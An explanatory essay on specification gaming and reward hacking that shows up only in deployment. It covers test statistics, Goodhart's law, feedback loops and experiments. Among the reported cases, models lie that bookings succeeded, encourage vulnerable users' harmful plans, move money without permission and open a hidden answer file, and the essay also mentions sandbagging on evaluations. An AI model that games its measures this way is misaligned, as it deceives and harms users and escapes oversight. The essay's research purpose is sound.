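# Specification gaming that appears only in real deployment

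## What it means for an exploit to appear only in deployment

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's stated objective, or the measure that stands in for it, but defeats the purpose behind it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, gives a definition that later papers still cite and collects around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Most of the examples come from games and simulated robots, where the people who wrote the objective could watch the result and correct it before anyone depended on the system.

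An exploit satisfies a system's measure in a way nobody wanted. It is deployment-only if people observe it in real use and the pre-release tests did not show it. Deployment here means use for real work by real people, including the developer's own staff. A pre-release test is any evaluation, simulation or red-teaming exercise (an organised attempt to provoke failures) carried out before deployment.

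Papers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, treats them as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses "reward hacking" for a model that learns to exploit a faulty reward during training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for a finished model that exploits a flaw in its task. The narrower sense of "reward hacking" is more useful because it distinguishes the cases in which the measure is a training reward. "Deployment-time" gaming can also appear in tests, since the second paper measured it in eight artificial settings.

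### An invented example

A hypothetical company sells accounting software and uses a language model to answer support tickets. The company wants its customers' problems solved but can't easily observe whether they are, so it gives the assistant one point for every ticket that closes. A ticket closes when the customer agrees to close it or hasn't written for three days. The count of closed tickets is the proxy, the quantity the company measures and rewards in place of what it wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says developers train on proxies because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe.

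Before release, the company tests the assistant on simulated customers played by a second language model. Though nobody planned it, these customers always accept when the assistant proposes to close the ticket, so the assistant earns its point in every conversation. Real customers refuse if their invoices still won't print. But they are also busy, and many stop writing after the assistant has asked them for the same screenshot three times. Three days later the ticket closes and the assistant gets its point. Tiring people out is an exploit, a particular behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the purpose, and it works only where customers can leave.

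*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy leaves no room for hacking only if the proxy or the true objective is constant, meaning that it takes the same value whatever the system does. The exception is a proxy that ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does. With the simulated customers, the proxy was constant because every conversation earned one point, so the assistant could not raise its score by wearing customers out. The company might have noticed that the assistant could not raise its score by helping them either.

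A model can game a specification in deployment even when nothing is scoring it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats the user's prompt as a proxy too, because the prompt states only part of what the user intends, and an agent can follow it to the letter while violating that intention. A model can therefore game its user's instructions months after its training ended.

### What real use adds

Tests often lack five features of real use, and an exploit could depend on any of them.

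- Real tools and permissions: an exploit may need a live payment system or write access to a database, where the test had a harmless copy with canned replies.
- Long horizons, the horizon being how long or for how many steps a system works on one task without human input: an exploit may come within reach only after hundreds of steps.
- Unusual users: an exploit may need a person whom the testers did not imagine, such as one who takes flattery for good advice.
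- Live feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the people, data or rewards that shape its later outputs: an exploit may need that change to build up over weeks.
- A new task mix, the task mix being the proportions in which different kinds of request reach the system: an exploit may need a kind of request that was scarce in the tests and is common in use.

In the ticket example the missing feature is a kind of user, though hardly an unusual one.

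The same features recur in recent writing on why tests fall short. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists live tools, sessions and permissions among the things deployment adds to a model, and long horizons among the conditions it operates under. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a system assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once it has more powerful tools, other users or another institution around it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points to human-AI feedback loops and to distribution shift, in which real inputs drift away from the data developers used to train and test the system. These arguments cover failures of every kind. They establish that an exploit could depend on such a feature, but experiments and case records are needed to determine how many do.

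Of the five, the feedback loop changes the problem most. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that designers usually assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. That is true for an agent in a sealed simulator. In the real world, every specification has a physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in somebody's head, and an agent can affect either. Their example is a hypothetical traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences. It can score well by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. The support assistant's score could rise in a similar way. If customers find it useless for hard problems, they stop opening tickets about them, and the share of tickets that close goes up.

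### Three reasons for a miss

An exploit that appears in deployment after clean tests may have been impossible in those tests. In the ticket example, the simulated customers could not leave, so running more conversations with them would never have shown anyone giving up.

The exploit may instead have been possible in testing but too rare to turn up. Suppose the company repairs its simulator so that simulated customers leave when the assistant repeats itself. If the assistant repeats itself only over one obscure fault that comes up once in several thousand conversations, a trial of 500 conversations will most likely miss the exploit.

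An exploit can also seem to appear only in deployment because it occurred in testing but nobody measured it. For example, simulated customers might leave in large numbers, and the transcripts might show this, but the test report gives only the percentage of tickets closed.

An exploit strictly needs deployment to appear only if it was impossible in the tests. A larger test would catch an exploit that was rare, and a better grader, or a person reading transcripts with the right question in mind, would catch one that went unmeasured. An exploit that was impossible in the tests can still be found before deployment, but only if a developer guesses what is missing and builds it into a new simulation. Later sections group cases by whether the exploit was rare, unmeasured or impossible in the tests, as far as the published accounts allow.

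Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, reach a similar division from software engineering. In their notation a developer or agent revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it against written requirements *R* under a model *M* of the environment:

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

But *R* only approximates what the stakeholders intend, *I*, and *M* only approximates the real world, *W*. The difference between *R* and *I* is the requirement gap, and the difference between *M* and *W* is the model gap. There is also an evaluation gap when *E* accepts a *P* that breaks *R* in some situation that *M* does include, often because testing missed that situation.

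An exploit that was impossible in the tests falls into the model gap, because the company's model of its customers left out their freedom to leave. A rare exploit usually falls into the evaluation gap. An unmeasured one most often falls into the requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the assistant must not exhaust people, though it can also violate a written requirement that the evaluator never checked. The mapping matters because Krentsel and colleagues argue that a sound proof can in principle close the evaluation gap for fixed *R* and *M*, but that nobody can generally certify that the other two are closed in a changing world. More testing is an effective way to catch rare exploits, but it does much less to correct a wrong model of the world.

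They also exclude from reward hacking any fault that merely slips through the evaluation gap. If an agent removes a program's locks to make it faster, and the test workload never triggers the resulting clash, they count that as reward hacking, but they don't count a timing error that testers happened to miss. The useful part of this distinction is the requirement that the behaviour raise the score. An assistant that crashes on Cyrillic names has a bug, because crashing did not increase its count of closed tickets. But how the tests missed a behaviour doesn't determine whether it is gaming. If an assistant earns points by tiring customers out, that is gaming, whether the tests missed it through bad luck or bad design.

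In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe a method that replays real past conversations with an unreleased model. They write that it largely reduces coverage to two problems: simulating enough conversations, and auditing them sensitively enough to notice misbehaviour. The first problem is rarity, and the second is lack of measurement. An exploit can still be impossible in the replay if it depends on something the replay leaves out, such as the state of live tools or a user's gradual adaptation to the new model.

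Missing measurement is probably the easiest of the three to underrate. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) attributes 10 per cent of the incidents it labelled, which cover AI failures in general and not just gaming, to failures of the measuring apparatus. It considers this class the most likely to be underreported, because no alert fires. People also mistake failures that nobody measured for failures that can appear only in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report infers that some harms surface only during deployment, but the researchers found these errors by experiment. The benchmarks had missed them because they didn't test for them.

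### Exploits from training and exploits from use

An exploit that first appears in deployment may have arisen earlier. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* holds as a principle that the stage at which a failure appears should be separated from the stage at which its enabling condition entered the system. For specification gaming, the main division is between exploits that a model learned in training and uses in deployment, and exploits that it learns from deployment.

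In the training case, the model already has the habit at release, and real use provides the situation that triggers it. The support assistant might have learned from quite different tasks to ask for more information whenever it is stuck. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found experimental support for this kind of carry-over. They compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for step-by-step reasoning. In all four pairs the later model gamed its specifications more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits with much of this training being mathematics and code. The study did not test long coding or computer-use tasks, which make up much of the work agents now do.

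An exploit can also be learned from use after release. Suppose the company keeps training its assistant on live results. Each customer who gives up earns the assistant a point, which makes it slightly more likely to be tiresome in later conversations. Even a perfect test of the released version would find no exploit, because that version does not yet have it. An exploit learned this way should become more common after release, whereas one learned in training should appear at a fairly steady rate as soon as the occasion arises. A shift in the mix of tasks can make this difference harder to see.

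### Test recognition and deception

A model can also behave well in tests and badly in deployment because it recognises when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models as increasingly likely to identify tasks as evaluations, and experiments have shown models "sandbagging", or performing worse in an evaluation than in other contexts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched their models' visible reasoning for remarks about being in a test and found very few, though they call this a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

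The exploit in the ticket example doesn't depend on the assistant recognizing a test. If a simulated customer can leave, the assistant will wear that customer out too, even with the word TEST at the top of every message. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would be patient with that simulated customer and wear out real ones in deployment. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice because making a test more realistic usually both adds the condition the exploit needs and removes the signs of a test. Separating them takes an experiment that changes one of these and holds the other fixed.

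In strategic deception, a system hides what it does from people because they would stop it. Specification gaming doesn't require this. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's goal, and remark that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Krakovna and colleagues describe a case closer to deception, in which a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. This misled the human evaluators, but a reward for whatever looked like a grasp is enough to explain it, without any plan to mislead. The support assistant conceals nothing, and its transcripts are in the company's own database.

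### Release in stages, and watching real use

If nobody is hiding the exploit, developers can plausibly find it by examining real use, through staged rollout or deployment monitoring. A staged rollout releases a system to successively larger groups, and the developer can stop or reverse it at each stage. Deployment monitoring uses automated or human review of real use to find and stop unwanted behaviour. Advocates propose these practices as substitutes for detection before release because an exploit that depends on real use will first appear there, and it does less damage when the system has few users, is being monitored, and can still be withdrawn.

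## Why tests can miss an exploit: probability, long tasks and feedback

Whether a test shows an exploit depends largely on the exploit's incidence, meaning how often it occurs per conversation, turn or session. Suppose the accounting company's support assistant wears a customer out in a fraction *p* of conversations. Suppose also that the conversations are independent, so that what happens in one doesn't change the chances in another. A single conversation then passes without the exploit with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* conversations all pass with probability

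(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an exploit occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 and a company tests 1,000 conversations, the probability that the company will miss the exploit is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the exploit at least once, the company must bring the chance of a miss down to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

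because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. At 1 in 10,000 the company needs about 30,000 conversations.

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse and call it the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*. A test of 1,000 conversations that finds no exploit is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures, as a first-order approximation. Over a million conversations, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 customers worn out by the exploit.

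*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. In the formula, thoroughness is the fraction *d* of exploits that the company's grader recognises, so the test reports exploits at a rate of *pd* instead of *p*. A grader that recognises one in five raises the requirement from 30,000 conversations to 150,000. If nobody has set the grader to look for exhausted customers, *d* is zero and the test will miss the exploit at any sample size.

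Runs in real test sets may also not be independent. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs many of its tasks several times with the same agent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83 per cent of METR's sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. These figures describe task outcomes, not exploits, but if exploits cluster in the same way, repeated runs of one prompt add little information. In the extreme case, where the prompt alone decides whether the exploit occurs, running 100 prompts ten times each is equivalent to 100 independent trials instead of 1,000, and the chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 exploit rises from 90 to 99 per cent. Statistical forecasts can extrapolate from a small sample, as *Forecasting Rare Language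 Model Behaviors* (2025) does from the ten riskiest queries in a test, but they too depend on which queries the test contains.

### When the test lacks what the exploit needs

The company can measure *p* only in its test, and what it cares about is *p* in use. For an exploit that needs some feature of real use,

*p* = *f* × *r*,

where *f* is the share of conversations that have the feature and *r* is the rate of the exploit among those conversations. Say that 2 per cent of real customers are busy enough to give up, and that the assistant wears out 5 per cent of them. The incidence in use is then 0.1 per cent, which a test of 3,000 realistic conversations would probably reveal. If the simulated customers can't leave, though, *f* is zero in the test, so *p* is zero as well, and the chance of a miss is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1 for every *n*. After a million clean conversations the company could put a 95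 per cent limit of 3 in a million on the exploit, but only among customers who cannot leave.

If the company correctly guesses the missing feature, it can test for the exploit with far fewer conversations. In a simulation where every customer is ready to give up, *f* is 1 and the company needs only 3/0.05 = 60 conversations, from which it would learn more than from the million. The same reasoning applies when the feature is rare in the test rather than absent, since halving *f* doubles the required sample.

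### Long tasks

For an agent that works through many steps without human input, the length of the task matters as well. If each step carries a chance *q* of the exploit, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one exploit in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ.

If *q* is 0.001, the exploit appears in about 2 per cent of 20-step tasks and about 86 per cent of 2,000-step tasks. If a developer tests on short tasks and sells to customers with long ones, the exploit could go from rare in testing to usual in deployment without any change in the model.

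As long as the steps are independent, the developer can make up for short tests by running more of them, because the chance of seeing the exploit depends only on the total number of steps. A set of 150 tasks with 20 steps each gives a 95 per cent chance, the same as a single task of 3,000 steps.

Steps are not independent when an agent keeps trying after failed attempts. An agent that has tried six honest repairs on a failing program has fewer left to try. If it continues, it may turn to options it would have passed over at the start, such as editing the check that reports the failure. Suppose the chance of this is zero for the first 50 steps and 0.002 per step afterwards. No number of 20-step tests will show it, because they end before the agent has built up the necessary history of failure, but a 2,000-step task will show it about 98 per cent of the time. Dependence between steps can also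 lower the risk. An agent that finds an honest solution early may stop there, and the formula for independent steps would then overestimate the risk.

Most research on how risk changes during a task concerns ordinary failure, and researchers disagree about the pattern. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing next. Under that model, the tasks an agent can complete 80 per cent of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete 50 per cent of the time. Ord later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

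Zhao objects that success rates across different tasks cannot establish that the risk per step declines, because the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk per step and the other half 0.1 per cent. The average risk starts at 0.55 per cent. After 300 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks and the average risk is about 0.16 per cent, even though no task became safer. Repeated runs of the same task can help to show whether the risk itself falls or only the mix of tasks changes. Under several assumptions that the data cannot verify, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in an older release of METR's data. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR estimated human working time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a risk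 that accelerates over long runs, with success collapsing in as few as 16 self-directed steps.

If failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, agents will more often face situations where persistence matters. But a failing agent may also give up or hand in bad work, and neither study counted exploits.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In their basic model, a regulator wants a high value of some goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, so it accepts only states where *M* exceeds a threshold. For the support company, *M* is the number of closed tickets and *G* is the number of problems solved. The cause of the breakdown determines whether a test can expose it.

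In regressional Goodhart, the metric *M* equals the goal *G* plus random error. Selecting for a high *M* also selects for errors that raise it, so *G* falls predictably short of *M*. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves with mean zero and equal spread, the expected *G* is half of *M*. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, but a developer can see it before release by having people judge the highest-scoring outputs. With bell-curve errors the effect is fairly mild, since a higher *M* still goes with a higher *G*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are comparatively common, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top values of *M*. A metric could therefore look useful under mild selection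 in a test but be harmful under stronger selection.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds beyond their design tolerance. In the ticket example, customers might be happier after shorter conversations within the ordinary range, but not after a single curt sentence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. A test can show it only by optimising as hard as the deployed system will. A developer who picks the best of ten drafts in testing but the best of 1,000 in use has left the tested range, and so has one who continues training after release.

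Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the world rather than selecting among things already there. For example, somebody who builds many windmills where the wind is strong changes the wind. The support company's old records might show that most customers who fell silent had had their problems solved. An assistant that produces silence by asking for the same screenshot three times breaks the link between silence and solved problems, and the old records could not reveal this. An interactive test could, if it let the assistant act and measured solved problems separately from closed tickets. Some cases can be detected without live users. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical reward model (a model that scores outputs in place of human judges) that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against it produces longer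 answers that are no better, which a developer could discover with a panel of readers.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The usual story is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant when the regulator chose the metric. If the agent is an AI system, this comes close to describing specification gaming. A test can reveal it if the system is capable enough and the test includes that cause. The models in the 2022 reward-model study were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, so the study was not expected to capture adversarial effects, and it advises caution about extrapolating from its results.

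The agents can also be people. If customers discover that the assistant offers a credit to anyone who threatens to keep a ticket open, they will start making threats. Testers paid by the hour gain nothing from threats and may never try them. To find this kind of exploit before release, a test needs participants who have something to gain and enough time to learn how.

### Feedback from people who change

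People also react to a system without trying to get anything out of it. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome that it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), which traces the notion of performative risk to Perdomo and colleagues, regards the effect as common wherever predictions concern people. Perdomo and colleagues set out the framework in 2020. Write *θ* for a model, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that it meets once people are using it, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for its loss on a case *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

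PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A pre-release test draws its cases from *D*(*θ*₀), where *θ*₀ is the previous model. A developer can measure the new model's loss on that distribution exactly and still be wrong about what will happen after release.

Suppose a chatbot earns a point whenever a user rates its answer highly. It offers a comforting falsehood, and gets the point, in 5 per cent of requests for reassurance and never in other requests. Requests for reassurance make up 10 per cent of the test, so the measured incidence of the exploit is 0.5 per cent. In deployment, users bring the new model more of their worries because its manner is warmer than the old one's, and the share of such requests rises to 20 per cent. The incidence is then 1.0 per cent, or 10,000 falsehoods per million requests where the developer expected 5,000, even though the model behaves just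 as it did in the test on any given request.

A developer who kept separate test results for each kind of request could correct this estimate after seeing the new task mix, provided the 5 per cent rate within the category stayed the same. But users who have come to rely on the chatbot may ask for reassurance about more serious things, or push harder for the answer they want, which would change that rate.

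The developer might also retrain the model on the new data, and keep retraining it as more data arrive. Under some conditions this process settles at a stable point, where the model fits the distribution that it produces, but the outcome can still be bad. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a support assistant could predict that certain customers will give up, and be right because it then stops helping them.

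The warmer chatbot changed its users by accident, but a learning system can also change its own inputs because doing so raises its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when this happens. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away exists whenever doing so would raise the score, but the learning algorithm may never learn to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. For example, a recommender that learns only from the current click cannot learn how today's article affects tomorrow's audience.

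Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests to find out what reveals an exploit. In one, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The program is set up to value only the current round, so it should defect, and a basic learning algorithm did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer procedure that periodically replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best. Large groups then often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. One likely reason is that the outer procedure operates over a longer period than a single round, so it favours learners whose earlier cooperation raised their later scores. Another algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any outer procedure.

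They also simulated a news service, designed so that the articles shown change readers' interests and loyalty. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made the readership shift faster. This extra shift appeared only in learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so a developer who tested a weak version could see nothing wrong. Moving learners between copies of their environment, so that none benefited from changes it had caused earlier, nearly removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

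A one-layer network with simulated readers can show that this is possible, but not that it is likely. In practice, if the support company launches five versions of its assistant and keeps the one that closes the most tickets in a month, this selection may favour whichever version drove the difficult customers away, even if none of the five learned anything from live data.

### Very low failure rates

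Suppose that the test inputs match real use, nobody reacts to the system and every failure is plain to see. Testing still can't establish a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made this argument about software for aircraft, railways and other critical uses. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer who begins in near-complete ignorance of it. After *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of at least *t* more hours without one is

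*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failure. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. To have even odds of 10⁹ hours without failure, testers would first need to watch 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same reasoning, an exploit absent from the support company's 30,000 test conversations has even odds of appearing in the next 30,000, perhaps within a week of release.

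An observer with good reason to trust the system beforehand can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to claim a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours after only 10³ hours of testing, an observer must essentially believe the claim already. Experience with earlier products could justify some of that belief, but they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A developer who cites its previous model's good record has the same difficulty.

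Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examine the failure records of one command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't.

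How much this matters for specification gaming depends on the harm. If the company can tolerate one worn-out customer in 10,000, it can run the required test of 30,000 conversations. For an agent that could delete a customer's accounts, it might want a limit of 1 in 10 million, which takes 30 million clean trials. The first stage of a staged rollout needs just as many clean trials, although it supplies real inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe a different response in British nuclear guidelines, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers must get the rest of the safety from other measures, such as separate protective mechanisms. For the support company, that might mean backups and an assistant with no permission to delete anything.

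We can't use any of this theory to estimate how common deployment-only exploits are. The formulas take as inputs the incidence, the share of conversations with the missing feature and the strength of people's reactions. Manheim and Garrabrant list ways a metric can diverge from a goal but don't estimate how often each occurs, and Krueger and colleagues wrote their simulated readers' reactions themselves.

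## Experiments that add users, feedback, tools or longer tasks

Experiments can measure one of the numbers that the theory leaves open. A researcher who adds a missing feature to a test sets *f*, the share of conversations with that feature, and can then measure *r*, the rate of the exploit in those conversations. If there is less gaming in the same test without the feature, the feature probably caused the difference. Since 2024, researchers have tried this with gullible users, repeated feedback, longer tasks and extra tools, although some changed several things at once.

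### Users who reward bad behaviour

Chatbots often ask users for a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Developers have good reasons to train on these ratings, because they are free to collect and they track user satisfaction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users give a thumbs up to answers that harm them.

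The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers as those users would. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that learns from single ratings instead of comparisons between two answers. They repeated these rounds with the updated model until its ratings stopped improving.

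In the first runs, every user gave ratings that the model could exploit. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, where users wanted support for plans such as taking drugs or stealing, it learned to encourage those plans. The model rarely did either before training, but both behaviors appeared within a few rounds. The researchers could see when the model lied to users because they could read every tool call.

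Therapy clients are unlikely to all reward encouragement of this kind, so the researchers next made only 2 per cent of them exploitable. The model saw background notes implying that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98 per cent seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. After training, the model encouraged the exploitable users' harmful plans and gave everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the notes did not mention gullibility, so some other difference between the groups was enough for it to tell them apart.

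Public benchmarks mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original. With 2 per cent exploitable users, the difference disappeared. The likely reason, which Williams and colleagues also give, is that the benchmark questions looked nothing like the conversations in which the model had learned to misbehave, so *f* was close to zero in the benchmarks. Rarity doesn't explain the result, because even at 2 per cent, 150 conversations drawn at random from the training population would have had a 95 per cent chance of including an exploitable user.

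One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the filter caught much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from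 the borderline conversations that got through.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers decided who was gullible and what those users would reward, and they call the feedback in one of their four settings unrealistic. Conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show any further harm. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users if that group exists and the model can recognise it, but not how many such users there are. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes settings. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 was a later case involving real users' ratings.

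Later experiments tested whether finished models treat customers differently without any such training. In one setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told a model to send each customer a link for rating its service after the conversation. Some simulated customers were friendly and satisfied, and others were belligerent. The researchers measured gaming by how much more often the model withheld the link from the belligerent customers. In another setting, an email assistant decided which messages its user should read. The experiment compared how it handled a message recommending a rival email assistant with how it handled an otherwise similar message recommending a new assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program.

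These comparisons are well controlled because each changes a single fact that should matter only to a model seeking a good rating or protecting its own position. All the frontier models gamed at least some of the time in most of the study's eight settings. Average rates were highest on easy coding problems with a faulty test, multiple-choice questions that revealed which wrong answer would score well, and a sales quota that the model could meet only with invalid sales. Rates were lower for dodging an angry customer's rating, so selective treatment of users may depend more on training with user ratings than the other exploits do, though eight settings are too few to be sure.

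### Feedback within a single deployment

A feedback loop can change a model's behaviour without further training, because the results of the model's earlier actions become part of its input. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied two ways this happens.

In output refinement, the model uses feedback to rewrite its earlier output. Pan and colleagues had models write tweets and revise them over several rounds to make them more engaging. Engagement rose from round to round, but so did toxicity, which was a way of getting attention even though nobody had asked for it.

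In policy refinement, feedback changes which actions the agent will take. The experiment gave agents tasks to carry out with simulated tools that returned errors. In the paper's example, an agent has to pay an invoice from an account that holds too little money. After the payment fails, the agent moves money from another of the user's accounts without permission. In the experiment, agents broke more of the constraints on their tasks as they encountered more errors.

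Both experiments compare earlier and later rounds of the same task. A test that asks for one tweet, or stops at the first error, covers only the beginning. The main weakness is that language models simulated the readers and the tools, so the size of either effect could depend on how those models portray an audience or a bank. The models Pan and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

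Newer models showed a similar delay. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) placed a mock filesystem around text games and planted exploits in it, so that software could record when an agent used one. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered earlier ones. A file elsewhere in the filesystem contained the answer. Three models, GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often played several games before first opening it. Once an agent had opened the file, it almost always did so again. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it.

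A one-game test would have missed many of these cases. The Wordle results look rather like the previous section's imagined agent, which has no chance of gaming for 50 steps and some chance afterwards. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive", but there are simpler explanations. An agent that has found the file once has its location in memory. Some runs may also have been more prone to cheating from the start, which would make cheating more common after a first instance even if the first did not cause the second. Wiping an agent's memory after its first exploit would help separate these explanations.

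### Longer tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks in this group of experiments. Its 30 programming projects range from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. An agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, and can revise its program against those tests as often as its budget allows. The researchers then run held-out tests the agent has not seen.

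The two sets of tests differ in kind. Visible tests check one feature at a time, while held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a held-out test would do both in a single query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a program that truly meets it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

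Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_held-out,

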